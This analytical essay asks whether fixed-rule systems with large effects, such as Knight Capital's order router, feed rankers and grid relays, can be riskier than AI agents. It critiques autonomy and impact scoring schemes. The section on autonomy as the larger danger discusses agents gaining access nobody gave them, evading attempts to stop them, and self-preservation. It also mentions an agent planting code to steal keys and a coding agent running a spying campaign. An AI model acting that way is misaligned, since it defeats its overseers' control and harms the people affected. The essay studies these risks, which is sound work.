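# When weakly autonomous systems with large real-world effects pose the greater risk

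## What autonomy, efficacy and "greater risk" mean

Weakly autonomous systems follow fixed rules or pursue one narrow objective, with little or no choice of goal or method. A stockbroker's order router, for example, splits orders by preset rules and sends the pieces to exchanges. In 2012, a faulty router nearly ruined the American firm Knight Capital within an hour. A social network's feed-ranking system scores posts by how likely each user is to react to them, and the scores determine what billions of people see first. A flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it contributed to two fatal crashes.

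None of the three makes many choices of its own. Much of the current worry about AI is instead about AI agents, which take a goal from a user and work out the steps themselves. Some rules are also autonomy-based, meaning that they apply, or apply more strictly, when a system acts or decides with little human involvement. If simple systems can do at least as much damage as agents, regulators who rely on such rules may overlook serious risks.

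Whether weakly autonomous systems with large real-world effects pose the greater risk depends a good deal on what the terms mean. "Autonomy" has two meanings that writers often conflate. "Efficacy", a system's power to cause changes in the world, is hard to score, and "greater risk" has three readings that can lead to different conclusions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that "agent" also still has no standard definition, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, stress different properties when they define it.

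### Scoring autonomy and efficacy

A careful attempt to keep autonomy and efficacy apart comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of the agent's goals, and generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Autonomy for them is the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt its levels from the scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars, and "principal" is their word for whoever directs the system:

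- A.0, no autonomy: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it carries out a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- A.2, partial: it carries out a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take over.
- A.3, intermediate: it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it does every task by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
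- A.5, full: it does every task without oversight or control.

Efficacy has two ingredients. One is how much control the system has over what happens in its environment, which runs from observation only, through constrained and intermediate impact, to comprehensive impact, where the system approaches full control. The other is how much that environment matters to human life. A simulated environment has firm boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment the system reaches the real world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment it acts on tangible objects with nobody in between, and the changes persist. Crossing the two ingredients gives a matrix:

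| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Apart from the row of zeros, each score is the sum of points for impact and environment. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact earn one, two and three points. A simulated environment adds nothing, a mediated one adds one point and a physical one adds two. Total control of a simulation and a small effect in the physical world therefore both score E.3, which is odd for a number that should track danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgments heuristics and want a closer analysis of each sector before anyone relies on them.

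The router, the feed ranker and the flight-control function all seem to belong at A.1 because each performs a single automated task, but their efficacy is much harder to determine.

The flight-control function's environment is clearly physical, but its level of impact is ambiguous. An agent has constrained impact if it has few available actions *or* if its actions have limited effects, and intermediate impact if it has many actions *or* more powerful ones. The function meets both definitions because it can do only one thing, but doing it can bring down an airliner. It scores E.3 if one judges impact by the number of actions, and E.4 if one judges it by their power. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 chatbot that could operate a computer, also scores E.3.

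The feed ranker fits the mediated column well enough, so it can score no higher than E.4, however many people it reaches. It might score much lower. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 an E.2 because it can influence what people think and decide but cannot act online by itself, and the same reasoning would put a ranker for billions of users at E.2 too. The matrix does not account for the number of users, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say later in the paper that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases the agents' efficacy.

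Electronic markets fit none of the columns. An exchange's computers match the router's orders without a person interpreting them, so the market is not a mediated environment. It is not physical, because nothing tangible moves, and it is not a simulation, because the money is real and nobody can reset it. This gap is surprising, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy by contrasting a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars.

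A display that warns of incoming missiles scores E.0 in every column because it only observes, even though false alarms on such displays have put nuclear forces on alert. The score would be higher if the officer who reads the display counted as an intermediary, as ChatGPT's users do. But then almost no deployed system would qualify as "observation only", because someone reads the output of nearly every one.

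The paper anticipates part of this in a footnote, which suggests that speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility could improve the matrix. These are the properties that make a router or a feed ranker worth worrying about.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring causal impact by empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions can influence what its own sensors later pick up. Formally, it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions A to its later sensor readings S, which is the maximum of the mutual information I(A; S) over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would treat anything above zero and below 0.33 as constrained and anything from 0.67 upwards as comprehensive. The measure looks like a poor guide for simple systems, because a router that sends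 orders and never reads the results has an empowerment near zero, however many shares it buys.

### What the two scores imply for oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the more autonomous a system is, the stronger its oversight should be. Systems at A.1 may need only simple oversight, such as periodic review, because their actions are predictable and narrowly limited. Systems at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a means of override. For efficacy, they advise the most rigorous oversight for systems at E.5, such as fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure, because these could have widespread and irreversible effects.

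One system can be both. Power grids use relays that cut off blocks of customers when the frequency of the current falls below a set value. Such a scheme performs one task by a fixed rule, which makes it A.1, and across a whole grid it is a controller of critical infrastructure. The advice on autonomy would have someone look at it now and then, while the advice on efficacy calls for the strictest regime available. The paper takes the dimensions one at a time and contains no rule for combining them. Nor do its worked examples expose the problem:

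| System | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | A.3 | E.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 |
| Waymo (driverless taxi) | A.4 | E.4 |

AlphaGo is a case of moderate autonomy with hardly any efficacy. The opposite corner, low autonomy with high efficacy, is empty.

The two pieces of advice are compatible on a charitable reading, in which autonomy determines how closely someone must watch a system while it runs, and efficacy determines how much testing and assessment it needs before anyone switches it on. The wording partly supports this reading, since real-time supervision appears in the passage on autonomy, and safety measures and impact assessments appear in the one on efficacy. The relay scheme would then get a thorough examination first and a periodic review afterwards.

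A fixed rule is predictable in that the same input always gives the same action, but its effects also depend on which inputs arrive and on the state of everything around it. Lassiter and Bent describe this weakness in "reactive" software agents, which have condition-action rules and no internal picture of their surroundings. A purely reactive agent can act only in situations that its designers fully considered in advance. Periodic review of the rule might not reveal a situation that nobody had considered.

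### Discretion and human review

A thermostat switches on the heating when the temperature falls below a set point. It has no discretion, and nobody approves each switch. It is autonomous if the word means acting without human review, but not if it means having discretion.

Engineers have sometimes called a system autonomous only if it has discretion over what it does. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) quotes a definition from a report for the US Department of Defense, in which an automatic system follows a path that someone else has set, correcting for small disturbances, while an autonomous system directs itself toward a goal. A thermostat is automatic under this definition.

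The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the other sense in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. Its scale of "action autonomy", which originated in aviation, has four levels:

- No action autonomy: the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it at will.
- Low, or human in the loop: the system acts if a person agrees.
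- Medium, or human on the loop: the system acts unless a person vetoes.
- High, or human out of the loop: the system acts without human involvement.

Under this wording, a fixed threshold that triggers an action automatically ranks at the top of the scale. The OECD's framework covers control systems such as domestic heating controllers, so a thermostat has high action autonomy but no discretion.

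The framework assesses a system's consequences separately from its autonomy, and in two of its worked examples the more autonomous system has the smaller consequences. The OECD's experts rated AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program that learned by playing against itself, as having high action autonomy, but narrow deployment and no bearing on essential services. They gave a credit-scoring system low action autonomy because a bank employee acts on the score. But that system was broadly deployed, disrupting it would affect essential services, and the people it scored could not opt out.

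People also find autonomy hard to judge. The OECD asked members of the public and specialists to classify seven systems and analysed 151 complete responses. Average consistency was 56% on a system's level of autonomy, which had three possible answers, compared with 70% on risks to human rights and 68% on effects on well-being, which also had three. Of the 51 people who classified an online shopping recommendation engine, no more than half agreed on its level of autonomy. Some of the other systems had only a handful of respondents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the results suggest that different people may not apply a regulatory trigger based on autonomy in the same way.

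Other papers also define autonomy by the user's role, but are more careful to separate it from what the agent can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels, in which the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or, at the highest level, an observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator has little agency in the paper's sense, because its tools are so limited, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) borrows the five levels and places the system's reach, such as the data and other systems it may access, on a separate axis.

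Some definitions of autonomy combine discretion with freedom from review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as how far a system can choose and carry out its own actions with little human intervention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels have the same problem. A thermostat is A.1 because it automates a single task. But since that is its only task, it also performs all its tasks without oversight, which is close to the wording of A.5.

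*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by splitting the concept into four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without human mediation or intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed for a measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions build on one another or look far ahead. Discretion is close to underspecification, and the absence of review is close to directness of impact, so a system can score high on one and low on the other, as a router does.

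Chan and colleagues think that "autonomy" in ordinary use corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They give the example of a factory robot, which is highly autonomous because it can run for long periods without an operator, but which they say has no agency because its actions affect only the product it is making. This last claim is questionable because it assumes that the robot stays in its factory and works as intended. A robot that sent out a million faulty brake parts would affect people outside the factory without having any more discretion than before.

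Their definition of directness also uses "a human" for two different roles. A reviewer can stop an action before it takes effect, while an intermediary is someone through whose beliefs or behaviour the effect reaches the world. The officer at a missile-warning display is both. A social network's feed has billions of intermediaries but normally no reviewer for any particular ranking. A mediated effect, then, is one that reaches the world only through what people believe or do after seeing the output, whether or not anyone has checked it.

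*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test of a reviewer's role than the image of a loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. A person on the loop may not be able to intervene in practice. When a car brakes by itself in an emergency, for example, the driver has no time to correct it, although someone could still adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee careful review either, because a required signature puts the signer in the loop however routinely they sign. Baum and Laux therefore argue that effective oversight requires ability, information and authority as well as a causal position in the process.

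It is simplest to use "autonomy" only for discretion and to describe human review separately, by saying whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. The thermostat has almost no autonomy, and the person is out of the loop. An agent that plans a week's research but asks permission before each step has considerable autonomy, with a person in the loop.

There is also some evidence from practice that actions taken with little discretion can be riskier than actions taken with more. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks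 of system health averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. But the pattern is far from consistent, since the riskiest group of actions that Anthropic lists, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many of those cases were tests. The scores are a model's estimates, averaged over groups of similar actions, and Anthropic warns that averages can hide extreme cases.

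### Three readings of "greater risk"

Those risk scores measure single actions, which is only one way to compare dangers. Anthropic reports that only 0.8% of the tool calls in the sample appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The OECD lists three criteria that assessors typically use to set an AI system's risk level: how serious and how probable the harm is, how many people the system affects, and how much choice they have about it. It does not specify how to combine them.

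Calling one kind of system riskier than another could mean that each one does more harm on average, that all of them together do more harm, or that the worst harm they could do is greater. Which kind is riskier can depend on the meaning used. Suppose that 100 AI agents each cause $1,000 of expected damage a year, and that a million copies of a fixed-rule device each cause $1. An agent is a thousand times as harmful as a device, but the devices together cause $1 million of expected damage a year, compared with $100,000 for the agents.

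Suppose the $1 comes from a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a device does $10,000 of damage. If the devices fail independently, about 100 of them fail in a typical year and the bill stays close to $1 million. If they all share one fault that strikes every copy or none, the expected bill is still $1 million a year, but it comes from a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion at once. The expected harm per system and in total is unchanged, but the worst case is now 10,000 times as bad as an average year. A failure in which many copies or users of one system fail together because they share a fault is called a common failure.

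How we read "greater risk" also affects what counts as evidence. Crash rates per mile are evidence of harm per system. Incident counts are, at best, evidence of total harm, since they treat all incidents as equal. Accident investigations mostly show how bad harm can get, and show little about how often it happens. It is also debatable what counts as one system. A feed ranker could be counted as a single system or as one system per user, and the choice changes its harm per system by a factor of billions.

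A comparison also has to specify what stays fixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on how people assign causes, varies an AI system's autonomy while holding its efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. That is the right design for learning the effect of autonomy alone, but deployed systems are not matched in this way. With efficacy equal, more discretion may well mean more risk. The case that weakly autonomous systems are sometimes more dangerous therefore has to rest on their having more efficacy, or more copies that can fail together, than the agents people compare them with.

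## Theory: how harm grows without discretion, and why autonomy may still matter more

A system with no discretion can still do great damage if it acts quickly, if nobody stops it for a while, or if many copies of it share a fault. A simple model keeps these quantities apart. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it covers the loss from a single fault:

*loss = actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it × share of actions that are wrong × loss per wrong action × copies failing together*

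| | Fast fixed-rule tool | Slow agent with wide discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 1,000 | 2 |
| Minutes until someone stops it | 30 | 600 |
| Share of actions that are wrong | 50% | 5% |
| Loss per wrong action | $20 | $5,000 |
| Copies failing together | 10 | 1 |
| Loss | $3,000,000 | $300,000 |

One copy of the tool loses $300,000, the same as the agent, so the tool's total loss is ten times the agent's only because of the number of copies. Other changes would make the agent's loss the larger one. A breaker that halted every copy after one minute would cut the tool's total loss to $100,000. An agent that gained access to a larger account, where each mistake cost $100,000, would lose $6 million.

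The formula leaves out how often faults happen. If the tool fails once in 50 years and the agent once a year, the agent's failures cost more per year on average ($300,000 against $60,000).

An agent with discretion over its methods does more harm than a fixed rule only if that discretion changes one of the quantities that determine the harm. Its designers cannot list everything it might do, so testing misses more errors. Its mistakes may look like reasonable work, so people may take longer to stop it. It may also take actions that nobody planned for, which raises the loss per wrong action or, if it can start other agents, the number of copies.

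Discretion can also reduce the loss. An order router that can partly check whether its orders make sense might halt itself within seconds, while one following a fixed rule would keep sending them. Human review reduces the loss just as indirectly, because a person who must approve each action slows the system to a human pace and catches some errors.

### Where the straight-line model breaks

Under the formula, the thirtieth minute of a fault costs as much as the first. With feedback, early errors make later ones more expensive. If the tool's sales push a price down so that each minute of errors costs 10% more than the minute before, one copy loses about $1.6 million in 30 minutes instead of $300,000. Stopping it after 15 minutes would avoid about 80% of that loss, compared with 50% under the formula.

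Feedback can also be slow. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe a fictional algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so people with poor scores lose work and some turn to theft. Police also use it and arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm learns from reports of those arrests. It only answers questions, and nobody in particular is responsible for the result. The story shows that such a loop is possible, but it isn't evidence that one has occurred.

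Thresholds are another complication. A firm with $2 million in reserve can survive ten losses of $300,000 if it has time to earn the money back in between, but ten at once would bankrupt it and leave its creditors to bear the remaining losses.

Recovery reduces harm. If an exchange cancels 90% of the tool's trades, the loss falls to $300,000. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it, so a payment that nobody can recall is just as final when a fixed rule sends it. Recovery also depends on volume. A team that can undo 1,000 actions a day would need five months to reverse the tool's 150,000 wrong ones. The agent makes only 60, but someone may have to read all of its work to find them.

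### Tight coupling and shared faults

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of how ordinary parts combine to cause a disaster, based on two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, for example because two supposedly separate systems share a power supply. Tight coupling means that the process has no slack, such as spare stock or a waiting period, so one part's failure reaches other parts before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will occasionally combine into a major accident however careful the operators are.

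His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it was shut. Neither device had any discretion. Operators who believed the reactor had too much water cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Interactive complexity therefore makes errors in fixed-rule systems harder to foresee, as discretion does in agents. The tightness of coupling determines how much harm a delay does. Perrow also saw that operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but that tight coupling calls for quick, drilled responses. Taking discretion out of every part would not solve this dilemma.

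Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control have challenged Perrow's account. They found that some organisations run such systems for years with few serious accidents, which they credited to training and redundancy. Perrow's two properties are also hard to measure, so people may call a system complex only after it has failed. His account explains how accidents happen more convincingly than it predicts them.

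Engineers can loosen coupling on purpose. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose that a financial firm should automatically halt every AI agent that depends, directly or indirectly, on one that has failed its tests. In their simulation of 17 agents, the failure of a trade-execution agent halts six others and leaves ten running. One of the six only formats reports, but penalties for the failed and halted agents upstream raise its risk score from 4.8 to 29.8. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the penalties themselves, but the example shows that a system's individual score may reveal little about its position in a network.

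The ten copies of the tool can fail together without being connected, because they share a fault. Different organisations can end up in a similar position by adopting the same algorithm, which is called algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from one pool, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. If they rank candidates separately, the second firm often still gets its own first choice. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own evaluators, each firm can be better off using it whatever the other does, yet together they can hire worse candidates than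 if neither had used it.

Applicants may also lose when firms share an algorithm. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 12% of good applicants and an algorithm wrongly rejects 10%. Two firms with separate recruiters, whose errors are independent, will both reject a good applicant about 1.4% of the time. Two firms with the same algorithm will both do so 10% of the time, which is about seven times as often, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters.

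How much this matters overall is unclear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture, and a bound on the total loss does not show who bears it.

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) simulate two trading agents that rely on a shared signal. The chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the shared signal, because each agent's own chance of a loss also rises in the model, from 60% to 85%. Two unconnected agents would lose together 36% of the time in calm markets and 72% under stress, so sharing the signal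 adds about 3 and 7 percentage points. Aldridge and Krawciw also chose the 39.2% and 79.3% figures first, then solved for parameters that produce them. They cite a more persuasive real precedent from August 2007, when forced selling by one or more large quantitative funds spread losses to many similarly built funds that had no formal connection with them.

### The case that autonomy is the larger danger

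None of these mechanisms requires discretion. The argument that autonomy is nevertheless the larger danger has four steps:

1. A system that chooses its own means can gain access that nobody gave it.
2. It can work around attempts to stop it.
3. Its harm therefore has no fixed ceiling, whereas a fixed-rule tool can only repeat what its designers built it to do.
4. A danger without a ceiling deserves more concern than one with a ceiling.

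Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a scale that runs from a model whose output has no influence on what the program does next to one that writes and runs its own code. Below the top level, developers control which code the system can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the top level, the system can create security breaches that developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues therefore oppose full autonomy but accept systems over which people keep some control. Agents can already do a wide range of things when people misuse them. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cite a spying campaign disclosed in 2025 in which a coding agent carried out 80–90% of the attack.

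Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the main reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and want policy to focus on preventing capability from becoming power. Limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs serve that purpose. If they are right, a crude controller with authority over a power grid may need more attention than a highly capable agent in a sealed test environment.

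The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a skilled enough agent might get past the limits placed on it, and its capability would then give it power without anyone's permission. How serious this worry is depends on how well the limits hold against the agents in question. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies.

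The main support for the second step comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that agents are inherently selected for self-preservation, and that powerful self-preserving agents compete with people in many ways. The usual reasoning is that staying on helps with almost any goal, because an agent that has been switched off can't finish its task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that staying on can become useful to an agent for this reason, but adds that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI won't necessarily resist intervention.

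Simple systems can also be hard to stop, because people depend on them. Critch and Russell warn that if humanity comes to rely on AI to survive, it may be hard to get rid of even once it causes harm. An operator may hesitate for a long time before shutting down a payment network. But while dependence makes a shutdown disruptive, an agent that evades its operators could make one impossible. On this step, the argument that autonomy matters more seems stronger, at least for agents with the skill to evade control.

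The third step is weaker than it looks, because a fixed rule limits what the tool does but not the harm, which can grow through feedback, coupling and the number of copies. Agents can also be given limits. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that an agent that deals with customers should need human approval for any action above a set value, and that a second limit should cap the total over a period, since many small actions can add up. The second limit would also contain a fixed-rule tool. A cap of $50,000 per copy would have halted the invented tool after five minutes. The agent differs in that it might change or bypass the cap, so the third step holds only for agents to which the first two apply.

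On the fourth step, Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that people usually expect an unbounded danger to take the form of one decisive event, and so overlook smaller harms that accumulate until they pass critical thresholds. These smaller harms are what people usually call the ethical and social risks of AI. If she is right, systems that could never stage a takeover might still contribute to a catastrophe.

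Defenders of the conventional view can answer that slow harms, unlike a decisive event, leave time for correction. That is true only if someone notices the harm and has the authority to act, and with many separate systems, nobody may have that authority. But Kasirzadeh's argument also applies to agents, because their small harms can accumulate too. So it gives good reason to take simple systems seriously without showing that they are worse than agents.

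The direct evidence for a general link between autonomy and risk is also weaker than the confident wording suggests. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people increase with autonomy after examining 14 values, such as privacy and safety, using product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research. They did not compare how much harm different systems had done. Their closing example is the night in 1980 when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The example strongly supports human review, but it counts against a link between discretion and risk because the computers had no discretion.

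Bengio and colleagues also look beyond autonomy, defining agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to the system. Affordances are close to efficacy. Their proposed alternative, Scientist AI, keeps only the intelligence. It would help researchers and could serve as a guardrail around agents. These uses would make it a weakly autonomous system with potentially very large mediated effects. If many agents relied on the same guardrail, one mistake in it could cause the same failure in all of them.

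### Schemes that score impact and autonomy together

Organisations that must decide which systems get strict controls often put impact and autonomy into a single score. If they multiply the two, an agent outranks a tool with greater impact whenever its lead in autonomy, as a ratio, is larger than the tool's lead in impact. Narayanan and Nagaraj (a different Narayanan from Kapoor's co-author) use this formula:

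*risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access*

Impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and tool access up to 20. If both systems have a tool access of 10, a tool with the maximum impact and an autonomy of 1 scores 10.0, while an agent with an impact of only 3 and an autonomy of 4 scores 11.2. No system with an autonomy of 1 can score more than 14, so all of them fall into the lowest tier, which covers scores below 15.2 and requires only one test before deployment, a check on outputs.

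In this formula, however, "autonomy" means the absence of human review. A system gets a 1 if a person approves every action and a 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. An unsupervised order router with an impact of 10 would score at least 30 and land in the top tier. The formula misses systems whose output a person approves without being able to judge it. It also counts review twice, because the description of an impact of 10 already assumes that no human confirms the action.

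The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) scores a system from 1 to 3 on criticality, autonomy, access permissions and impact, then multiplies the four scores. It gives a system that recommends drug doses as an example of high risk and an agent that restocks a retailer's shelves as an example of medium risk, but the formula can reverse that order. The dosing system might plausibly score 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy because it only recommends, 2 for permissions and 3 for impact, a product of 18. The restocking agent might score 2, 3, 2 and 2, a product of 24. The document's worked example incorrectly gives the product of 3, 2, 3 and 3 as 48 instead of 54.

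Multiplication makes sense when one number is a probability and the other a loss. But autonomy levels are not probabilities, and a level of 4 does not mean that failure is four times as likely as at level 1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more broadly that multiplying capability, autonomy and access in every case would hide differences between mechanisms. It also notes that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy.

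Adding the scores does not remove the problem. Aldridge and Krawciw take a weighted average of four scores, each from 1 to 3: autonomy, reversibility, blast radius (how far the harm spreads) and how often the system's decision policy changes. A provisional threshold of 2.5 triggers mandatory controls. With equal weights, a rules engine for trading gets 1.5 to 1.75 and a learning trading agent gets 2.5 to 2.75, although both have the same blast radius.

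They also score a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, whose human managers borrowed heavily to bet on AI infrastructure. Its reported assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that autonomy and policy change alone would make the fund look safer than an AI strategy that trades on news. But when all four scores are weighted equally, the fund gets only 1.75 to 2.0, below the threshold of 2.5. A system with the lowest scores for autonomy and policy change can reach that threshold only if the other two scores carry at least 75% of the weight. Their reversibility scale is also inconsistent. A payments system gets a 1 because nobody can undo the harm of a wrongly declined payment, so irreversible harm lowers its risk score.

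OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, scores flaws in AI agents by starting with an ordinary severity rating out of 10 and only adding to it, so that severe flaws aren't averaged away. A separate discount for safeguards comes afterwards. The addition is the remaining distance to 10, multiplied by the share of ten agentic factors present and, by default, by 0.97. A flaw rated 7.0 in a rule-based tool with none of the factors stays at 7.0, while a flaw rated 4.0 in an agent with factors totalling 9 out of 10 rises to 9.2, from medium to critical. Even if the tool acts without approval and has broad privileges, its score rises only to about 7.6. OWASP advises using the final ranking to decide which flaws to fix first, so the agent's flaw would be fixed before the tool's.

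Liu and colleagues instead score systems on twelve dimensions and put any system with at least one "high" in the top tier. An order router qualifies because it has the authority to execute transactions, and a feed ranker because of its public reach, regardless of how autonomous they are. The drawback is that the top tier fills up quickly, and the scheme does not rank the systems within it. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of a "high", 72% of systems would be in the top tier.

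Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also assign a system the highest tier it reaches on any axis, even though they describe autonomy as multiplying the consequences of a malfunction. Their consequences axis covers critical infrastructure, financial markets and mass communication. But they define AI systems as language models and the agents built on them, which excludes conventional order routers and grid relays.

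*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* keeps its two axes separate instead of combining them into one score. One region of its chart holds the "supertool", which can take powerful and often irreversible actions, but only when a person triggers each step. The paper describes this design as highly viable even under strict compliance rules. That assessment depends on the person noticing when a step is wrong, and on each step being small enough to judge.

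None of the six schemes that assign scores or tiers has a separate entry for speed or for the number of copies that share a fault. So an assessor could give the same impact score to the invented agent, which makes six errors an hour, and the invented tool, which makes 500 a minute in each copy.

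## Investigations of trading failures

Regulators and researchers have reconstructed several failures of automated trading almost minute by minute, so real figures can replace some of the invented ones in the loss model. The software involved followed fixed rules, which were faulty in some cases and worked as their owners intended in others.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, set out what went wrong at Knight Capital in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, sent out small "child" orders until it had filled the customer's "parent" order. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

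The fault took nine years to assemble:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function, Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was full. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. To switch it on, the programmers reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
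4. From 27 July a technician installed the new code in stages and missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

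Knight had a warning about an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and its figures lagged when volume was high. Staff were supervising the system, but they had neither good information nor a procedure for disconnecting the router.

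Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old code in place there too. New orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers as well. In the loss model's terms, the attempted repair raised the number of copies that could fail together from one to eight.

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If it had lost money at a steady rate, an automatic cutoff after one minute would have saved about $450 million, or 98% of the total. The rate probably wasn't steady, because the failed repair sent more orders through the faulty code and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares. Its positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit might have stopped the router within about a second.

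Knight could have taken every precaution the SEC thought it should have taken without improving the router's ability to make decisions. A second technician could have spotted the missed server, and a simple comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it could have revealed the excess orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which covers brokers with direct access to exchanges.

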